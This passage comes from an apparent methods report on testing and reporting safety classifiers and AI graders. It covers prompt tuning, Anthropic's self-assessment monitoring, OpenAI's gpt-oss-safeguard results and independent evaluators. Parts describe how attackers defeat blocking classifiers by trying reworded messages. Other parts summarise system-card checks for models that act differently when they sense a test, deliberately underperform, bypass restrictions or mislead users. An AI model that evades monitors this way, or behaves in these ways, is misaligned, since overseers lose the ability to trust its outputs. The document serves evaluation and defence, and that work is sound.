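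*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) used this method with 13 public data sets, which covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, attempts to extract information, and ordinary requests. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, wanted a way to monitor safety classifiers when privacy rules forbid people from reading the traffic. They used a second model that takes an item and the classifier's verdict, and predicts whether the verdict is right.

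One version of the second model was GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. The researchers compared a fixed prompt with two prompts they tuned in DSPy on the other 12 data sets. The table gives averages over the 13 data sets.

| Safety classifier | Its own accuracy | Harmful items it missed | GPT-5.4, fixed prompt | GPT-5.4, tuned examples | GPT-5.4, tuned examples and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
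| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 59% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 76.1% | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 49% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 81.1% |

Tuning both the instruction and the examples gave slightly worse results than tuning only the examples for all three classifiers. Faulkner and colleagues suggest that a fixed, general instruction reduces overfitting to the types of attack in the tuning data. The differences are under 2 points, which is too small to establish this with 13 data sets. They also write that tuned examples are the best choice for all three classifiers, but in their results the fixed prompt was best for Granite Guardian.

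Tuning made little difference overall. Averaged over the three classifiers, GPT-5.4 was right 80.5% of the time with the fixed prompt, 81.4% with tuned examples and 80.2% with both parts tuned. Most of the improvement over the classifiers probably comes from GPT-5.4 being a stronger model, because when there are only two possible verdicts, checking a classifier's verdict amounts to classifying the input again.

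Results also varied widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 improved on the accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard in 9 or 10 of the 13 data sets, depending on the prompt, but on that of Qwen3Guard in only 6 to 8. In the rest, a team would have done at least as well by trusting the classifier every time. A team can't predict from an average over unseen data sets whether GPT-5.4 will improve accuracy on its own traffic.

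Faulkner and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models to predict errors. The best of these for gpt-oss-safeguard was right 76% of the time, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Its scores were still good for ranking, since gpt-oss-safeguard was right about 37 points more often in the highest-scoring fifth of verdicts than in the lowest. The researchers therefore recommend accepting high-scoring verdicts and sending the rest to a stronger classifier, without treating the scores as estimates of accuracy.

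A team that accepted only verdicts with high scores could keep 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the classifier, with an error rate of at most 10%. But the researchers found the score cut-offs using the labels of the unseen data sets. A team that can't label its traffic would have to guess where to put the cut-off.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can be too easy if two data sets are closely related. For example, two of the 13 are BIPIA and a version of it for computer code, so a method tested on one was probably tuned on similar attacks from the other. The team should set aside such data sets together. The results can also be misleading if all the data sets are public benchmarks, because these may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a particular service's traffic, and the model may have been trained on them. Synthetic data has its own peculiarities. In *Constitutional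 Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that refining a monitoring prompt further on such data did not improve results on more realistic data, and sometimes worsened them.

A team with only one source of labelled data can keep part of it out of tuning and test the prompt on that part. The part should differ from the rest, such as the latest month or a whole category of harm. This shows whether the prompt works beyond the cases it was tuned on, but not whether it would work on a different service or in another language.

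### High recall and determined attackers

Anthropic tested a classifier on categories of harm that it left out of the training data, and separately against people trying to get past it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Anthropic uses to find misuse of its Claude models. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

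On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they don't count harm that both missed. Some of the apparent false positives may also be real harm that the stronger classifier overlooked, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

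A Chinese news article, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026), gives more of Anthropic's results. Claude was trained to make these assessments on examples from a stronger Claude model, not just prompted to make them. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, recall on those categories hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. Across four model sizes, at a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. These results are good evidence that a capable model can recognise kinds of harm that its training examples did not cover.

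The results against deliberate attackers were much weaker. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block conversations as they happened reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. The method flagged 94% of high-priority conversations. If it had also stopped 94% of the successful attacks, the success rate would have fallen to about 5%.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's explanation is that blocking shows attackers which messages trigger the classifier, so they can keep trying new wordings. If a classifier catches 94% of wordings and an attacker tries n of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94ⁿ, which is 6% for one attempt, 46% for ten and 71% for twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better. But a wording that evades the classifier may be too vague to get a useful answer.

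The 78% and 94% come from comparing verdicts on conversations whose users could not respond to being flagged. In Anthropic's deployment, this is mostly still the case. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment has run since June without blocking anything; separate safeguards do that. Users do not see the assessments. Each evening, the system groups the day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. In one investigation, the system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

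Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may miss harmful activity when users try to get around its safeguards. It had written more generally, in a 2025 report on its safeguards, that their overall effectiveness may change as attackers and defenders adapt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, notes that attackers typically develop new ways around defences that used to work.

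A team that tunes a policy prompt on recorded conversations should expect lower recall against people who can see when the classifier blocks them. To measure the difference, the team needs testers who try to defeat the current prompt and can respond to its verdicts. The result will depend on the testers' skill and how many attempts they make, and it applies only to the prompt and model they attacked.

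### When the model changes

A service may replace the model behind its classifier because the provider has released a better one or is withdrawing the old one. Since only the model has changed, the team can detect the effects with its existing test set, but it needs to compare individual verdicts, not just overall accuracy. In the 2024 toxicity study by Ma and colleagues that Mitra and Mahmud cite, an update broke 10.9% of verdicts. At that rate, 22 verdicts on a set of 200 conversations would change from right to wrong, and accuracy would still rise if the update fixed 23 others.

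The models in that study are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Fu and colleagues found more recent evidence that a prompt's effect depends on the model, although they compared different models rather than successive versions of one. On five-object tracking, TextGrad's prompts raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 58.8% to 69.7% but lowered that of Phi-3.5-mini from 89.6% to 83.6%. The researchers had not tuned the prompts on either model. Wording that corrects one model's tendencies can be useless or harmful when used with a model that doesn't have them.

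Some tuned prompts transfer well, as GEPA's did, so the team need not discard a tuned prompt whenever the model changes. But it should score both the tuned prompt and the untuned starting prompt on the new model, and set a new threshold.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to shorten the prompt. The team can remove each rule that tuning added, rescore the prompt on data from another source, and restore the rule only if recall or the false-positive rate gets worse. This takes one scoring run per rule, and no new labels if the other data is already labelled. A rule for a rare harm can seem useless because the data contains no example of that harm, so the team should keep any rule that the policy requires. A shorter prompt may also score slightly lower on the original source, as TextReg's did on tracking puzzles.

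Tuning on data from several sources makes it less likely that a rule will fit only one of them. The team must apply its own policy to relabel every source, and decide how much weight to give each. Suppose one prompt catches 92% of the harm in source A and 60% in source B, and another catches 82% in both. If most of the validation set comes from A, the first prompt may have the better average but would be a bad choice for a service whose traffic turned out to resemble B. Judging each prompt by its lowest score on any source avoids this, but gives a small or badly labelled source a lot of influence.

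Fresh samples of traffic are the most direct remedy, because they contain whatever people are writing now, but they may be impossible to obtain. As Faulkner and colleagues explain, contracts and privacy policies can forbid people to inspect users' inputs, and some forbid other models to inspect them too. The team may then have to rely on messages that users report or agree to share. Those are a biased sample, since harmful messages that nobody objects to don't get reported.

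Even with full access, measuring missed harm takes many labels. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of a million messages. The team labels 200 of the flagged messages and finds 100 harmful, so the classifier caught an estimated 5,000 harmful messages. The team then labels 1,000 of the other 990,000 and finds one harmful, so the classifier missed an estimated 990. These estimates put recall at 83%. But one harmful message in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with anything from about 25 to 5,500 missed messages, so recall could be as low as 48% or above 99%.

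The team can narrow this range by labelling more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, where missed harm is more likely, and giving each of them less weight in the calculation. It could also run a stronger classifier on a sample and have people check the messages on which the two disagree. This takes more computing power and still doesn't find harmful messages that both classifiers miss.

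Counting flags takes almost no effort and requires no labels, but the number is hard to interpret. If the flagged share falls from 2% to 1%, there may be less harm, or people may have learned to evade the classifier. A sudden change in either direction is a good reason to label a new sample early.

Scheduled retesting catches changes that nobody noticed. Teams should rescore the old test set whenever the model changes and label new traffic at regular intervals. Rescoring mainly requires model calls, but testing on new traffic needs more labels than teams might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 85% to 75% between two separate samples, a team needs about 250 harmful messages in each. If it can collect only 40 harmful messages a month, it could combine six months of them, but new slang might then go unnoticed for half a year.

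A team can save labels by testing the current prompt on each new sample before adding that sample to the optimisation set, so that each message is used first for testing and later for tuning. The team also has to test the prompt on older messages from time to time, because a prompt repeatedly adapted to the latest traffic may stop recognising harm that was common a year ago and could return.

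## How prompt tuning is reported and checked

People outside the team that tuned a prompt usually see only a score and a few sentences about how the team got it. They can't tell from the score alone whether the prompt did well by chance, the labels were wrong or someone had read the test errors.

### What a reader needs to know

| Detail | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Full text of the tuned prompt and the starting prompt | Copied test examples, rules that contradict the policy, or a gain that looks large because the starting prompt was poor |
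| Model version and settings | A score for a model that the service doesn't use |
| Origin of the labels | Labels that follow another policy, or that come from a model related to the classifier |
| Size of each set, including the number of harmful items | A recall figure that depends on a handful of conversations |
| Number of candidate prompts tried | Selection bias |
| Who saw the test set, and when | Leakage |
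| Confidence intervals, and paired tests for comparisons | A gain within the range of chance |
| Results by category, language and source | A kind of harm that the prompt misses |

A reader can work out some of these details from others. If a report gives a recall of 90% on 50 harmful conversations without an interval, the prompt must have caught 45 of them, and its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If the team also reports trying 20 prompts on those same conversations and keeping the best, luck could account for about 8 points of the 90%. The count of prompts should include wordings that people tried by hand and abandoned, which are easy to forget.

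A score also has to support the claims people base on it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 blog post on tests for dangerous capabilities, criticises companies for usually not explaining why their results indicate safety. A report on a classifier can leave out the same kind of explanation. A recall of 85% may be plenty for spam but far too low for threats of suicide, so the report should state what level the service needed and when the team decided on it.

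When a detail is missing, the reader can't rule out the corresponding mistake, but the team may have run the check and not reported it. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the claim.

### The published scores of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Technical Report* on gpt-oss-safeguard compares six models as classifiers. The gpt-oss models in the last two rows are the general models from which OpenAI made the safeguard versions.

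| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

OpenAI measured *multi-policy accuracy* by putting several policies into one prompt and counting an item as correct only if the model's verdict matched the label under every policy. This is why the figures are so low. If the model's mistakes under different policies were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, and about 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so a developer with a single policy can't tell from these figures how often the model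 will be right.

OpenAI also doesn't give the size of this test set. The larger safeguard model beat gpt-oss-120b by almost 14 points, and about 100 items would be enough to distinguish that lead from chance. It beat GPT-5 thinking by only 3.1 points, which would take about 2,000 items to establish if the two models made unrelated mistakes, and fewer if their mistakes overlapped. OpenAI calls the lead over GPT-5 thinking "especially surprising", but without the size of the test set, readers can't tell how likely it is to be due to chance.

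OpenAI takes its internal labels from what it calls a "golden set", but doesn't say who labelled it. Models that OpenAI trained on its own labelling tasks might only have learned its annotators' habits. The results on the public data sets are somewhat reassuring. ToxicChat's labels come from outside OpenAI, yet the safeguard models improved on their general counterparts by about as much there (2.6 and 4.0 points) as on OpenAI's own moderation set (2.5 and 4.2 points).

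For ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt adapted from some of its internal policies. It doesn't print the prompt or say whether it tried others. The full ToxicChat test set has about 5,100 messages, of which roughly 7% are toxic. If OpenAI used all of them, an F1 near 80% is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so the differences of 1 to 2 points between the top four models could easily be due to chance unless a paired test showed otherwise. For the 2022 set, OpenAI used its internal policies and adapted one to allow for later changes. It says the difference between Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard on that set isn't statistically significant. OpenAI must therefore have run a test that it didn't print, so other checks missing from a report may also have been made.

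The models can reason at low, medium or high effort, but OpenAI doesn't say which level produced the classification scores. It also doesn't break those scores down by category, though it does so for the models' results as chatbots, a use it advises against. On requests about violent wrongdoing, for example, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe replies 74.4% of the time and its safeguard version 65.7%. Language models graded these replies, and the report gives neither the graders' prompts nor their error rates.

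### Prompted graders in system cards

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Many results in recent cards are verdicts by another model following a written prompt, so the same questions apply to them.

The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often treating a situation as a test affects the model's behavior. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the evidence connects this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

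The card therefore gives the scale, the cut-off and figures for earlier models. Cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete results still leave the prevalence unclear, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction. Readers would also want to know how often people agree with the judge near the cut-off, because a small shift in its scoring could move many transcripts from 5 to 6. The rise from 36% to 43% would need about 370 transcripts per model to be distinguishable from chance.

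Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a "lightweight" model-graded check for signs that the model had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from several versions of the model, including two partly trained ones and the final one. Stating the sample size and its source lets readers calculate what the check could detect. If a perfect grader found nothing in 1,000 transcripts, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. If the grader caught only half of such cases, the limit would be 0.6%, and higher still for the final model alone, which supplied only part of the sample.

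OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers different kinds of failure separately. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these include bypassing restrictions, misleading users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI also reports how well such tests predict real behaviour. In one study, models prone to "metagaming", roughly adjusting to what they think a test measures, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore more useful for ranking these models than for estimating how often they would misbehave.

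Cards can also contain mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and a changelog dated two days later lists corrections. Anthropic had put the wrong model's name on several figures and misdescribed the results in another. In OpenAI's technical report, two columns of a table carry the name of the larger safeguard model, although one evidently belongs to the smaller. A dated list of corrections lets people who have already quoted a number find out that it changed.

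### Anthropic's advice on evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a post on how to design, run and report safety tests, concedes that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests that someone built. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, lists the post's three priorities: define what to measure before testing, validate AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell improvements from noise. Anthropic also wants developers to document their test configurations, because seemingly minor choices, such as the order of answer options, can change the results.

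Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises a post that is mainly about testing chatbots, though much of it concerns the graders. According to the summary, a model acting as judge may overlook harmful information or favour longer responses or models from its own developer. It may also pass a response because it includes a warning, even when harmful instructions follow. A team could check for this by adding a warning to some responses it knows to be harmful and seeing whether the verdicts change.

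Anthropic recommends simulated conversations over single questions, and fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point. This catches harm that users extract gradually, but it can magnify a grader's false positives. If a grader judged each reply separately and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones, it would fail about 18% of entirely safe ten-reply conversations, assuming independent mistakes.

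Anthropic gives more specific advice in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying to its $5 million grant programme on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic asks applicants to calibrate graders against human experts' labels, report the agreement and read a sample of transcripts themselves. It suggests grading with a different model from the ones under test, and lists "a model grades itself or its relatives" as a common fault. Applicants should also measure harmful compliance and excessive refusal separately, and release enough code and data for others to reproduce the results.

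The guidance doesn't set a minimum level of agreement. Business Standard reports that in an August test by Anthropic, a model's judgements about AI safety research proposals agreed with those of experienced researchers 60% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agree with each other. The most useful figures for a safety grader are its recall and false-positive rate against the expert labels, because a reader can use them to correct a measured rate of harm.

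Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for single-turn tests. If a model passes 90% of 100 items, its true pass rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. With 1,000 items, the range narrows to 88% to 92%. The smaller set would show a serious problem but not a modest improvement. Anthropic also asks for results by severity level, and 100 conversations split evenly across four levels leave only 25 in each.

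### Meta's separation of evaluation from optimisation

In June 2026, Meta described a classifier that identifies what kind of data its systems hold, so that the right privacy rules apply. The task differs from moderation but has similar errors. A field called "age" may be a person's age, which needs protection, or how many seconds a system keeps a temporary file. A false positive restricts harmless data, and a false negative leaves personal data unprotected.

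Meta reports that hours of prompt optimisation produced only marginal improvement when the model worked from raw, noisy fields. Accuracy rose much more when Meta organised the evidence into a brief that listed signals for and against each classification, along with their sources. Meta also hid "circular" fields, presumably ones that already reveal the answer. Meta compares the two approaches only qualitatively, so it's hard to know how large either gain was. It is plausible that better evidence would also help more than better prompt wording in moderation, because a classifier that sees only the message "I'm going to kill you tonight" can't determine whether it refers to a game, however the policy is worded.

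Meta keeps evaluation independent of optimisation because a classifier's outputs "cannot become their own ground truth". The evaluation uses different models and prompts from the classifier's, and compares verdicts with human-reviewed labels. It uses *frozen reference sets*, labelled items that stay the same across versions, so that a change in score must come from the classifier. A new version must also pass tests called *regression gates* before it replaces the old one.

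What a gate lets through depends on its rule. Suppose a new prompt fixes seven verdicts and breaks six. A gate that only requires higher overall accuracy would let it through, but one that rejects any prompt that breaks more than three correct verdicts would stop it. A team could set a stricter limit for serious harms. Repeatedly checking prompts against the same frozen set can still fit them to it, and the set goes out of date, so the team also needs new samples.

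Meta's production system reduces its dependence on the prompt by using fixed rules for about 85% of requests and the language model for the rest. When the model shows a stable pattern, people can review it and turn it into a rule. Fixed rules suit database fields better than insults, because people don't normally reword the name of a field to avoid detection. The system also records the versions of the context, rules and prompt behind each result, so that someone can reproduce a decision later. Recording the prompt version with each verdict would help a moderation team just as much.

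### Checks that outsiders can run

An outsider with access to the prompt and the model can test the published score on *fresh labels*. If a team reports a recall of 85%, for example, an outsider might collect 100 new harmful conversations and find that the prompt catches 74. The plausible range for recall on the new conversations is 65% to 82%, so the published score seems too high for them. The cause could be leakage, selection bias, a different source of conversations or different annotators. Having the new annotators relabel some of the original test items, without seeing the old labels, would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

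*Repeated optimisation* tests the tuning method instead of a particular prompt. The outsider reruns the whole procedure with new random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the wordings that the optimiser model proposes. Every run uses the same test set, to isolate the variation that comes from tuning. If five runs produce test gains of 6, 5, 7, 4 and 6 points, the method works fairly reliably on this task. If they produce 6, 0, −1, 1 and 0, the published run was probably lucky, although its prompt may still be good. The check requires the optimisation and validation data as well as the code. Lumer and colleagues did this check themselves, with three runs.

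With the prompt and some labelled items, an outsider can also remove one line at a time and see which verdicts change. If removing a line that describes one odd conversation eliminates most of the gain, the prompt probably overfits that data set. A line whose removal changes nothing may be useless, or it may duplicate another line, so the outsider should also try removing both together. A line can appear to matter when it doesn't, either because verdicts vary between runs or because many lines were tested. If 12 lines had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one removal looked significant at the usual 0.05 level.

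Running the starting prompt and the tuned prompt on another underlying model shows whether the gain is specific to the original model. If the gain disappears, the published score can still be correct for the original model, but the result undermines a claim that the new wording expresses the policy better. Anyone can repeat the original test years later on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, whereas a commercial provider may have withdrawn its model by then.

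### A third-party comparison

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* shows how much an outside tester can disclose. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested specialist safety classifiers, a moderation service and prompted general models on 7,232 messages from three public data sets. It did this "in partnership with NVIDIA", whose Nemotron safety models were among those tested, and says it conducted the analysis independently. Readers should know about the partnership because choices such as which data sets to include can affect the ranking, but the partnership doesn't show that the results favour NVIDIA.

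Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts and the number of messages it used from each dataset: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. It reports F1, recall and the share of safe messages allowed. For many of the models, the instructions came from the developer's own template or interface. gpt-oss-safeguard needs a policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote one and used it unchanged on all three datasets. None of the prompts contains dataset names, labels or hints about a dataset's categories. This leaves much less room for selection bias than tuning a prompt for each dataset would.

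Readers can also use the published text to judge whether a policy suits a data set. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard exempts "benign mentions" of sensitive topics, and gives a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history as a safe example. This exemption probably helps on XSTest, where more than half of the messages are safe but contain alarming words. Any sensible general policy would need a similar exemption, and Artificial Analysis put comparable ones into the criteria it wrote for other models, so this isn't leakage. But a service with a stricter policy should expect a different score.

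The headline figure gives the three data sets equal weight, so a third of it depends on XSTest, which has only 6% of the messages. AI2 made both WildGuardTest and one of the competing classifiers, WildGuard, so WildGuard may already follow that test's labelling conventions. All three data sets are public and date from 2023 or 2024, so some models may have been trained on them. Artificial Analysis describes the work as less than a full benchmark launch and calls its prompted gpt-oss results exploratory. A team choosing a classifier could use the comparison to make a shortlist, then test the candidates on its own policy and labels.

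### Publishing prompts or showing them to an evaluator

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private. A published harassment prompt might reveal that an insult passes if its author claims to be reporting it, and people could then add that claim to their insults. Published test items can end up in the training data of later models, or teams can tune on them. In describing how Claude assesses its own conversations, Zhang and colleagues give the wording of the instruction only "for illustration".

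How much protection a secret prompt offers depends partly on what users can see. When a service blocks messages, attackers can discover many of its exceptions by trial and error, so hiding the prompt mainly slows them down. When users never see the verdicts, as in Anthropic's self-assessment, attackers could learn things from a published prompt that would otherwise be hard to find out. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out that the prompt contradicts the policy or contains a test example.

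A developer can instead give the private material to an independent evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

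The value of such a review depends on the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe an earlier METR review under weaker terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto is a problem for readers, because if companies can block critical reviews, the published ones are a selected group and will look too favourable, for much the same reason as the best of 20 prompts does. METR expects different terms in future.

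Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to address some of these doubts. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he proposes that government agencies or licensed outside organisations carry out mandatory tests of frontier models, with evaluators embedded inside the companies. The proposal concerns a company's most powerful models, so a small team with a tuned moderation prompt would still have to arrange its own review.

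Such a team has reason to keep only the prompt and the test items secret. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning the model version, the origin of the labels, the set sizes, the number of candidates, who saw the test set or the width of the intervals. Results by category are more sensitive, because attackers could target a kind of harm with very low recall, so a team might give that figure to the evaluator and publish it after fixing the problem. The evaluator could also keep the test set from the beginning, score only the final prompt and publish the result. If the team publishes a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code that changes if the text is edited, people could later confirm that the evaluator tested the same prompt.
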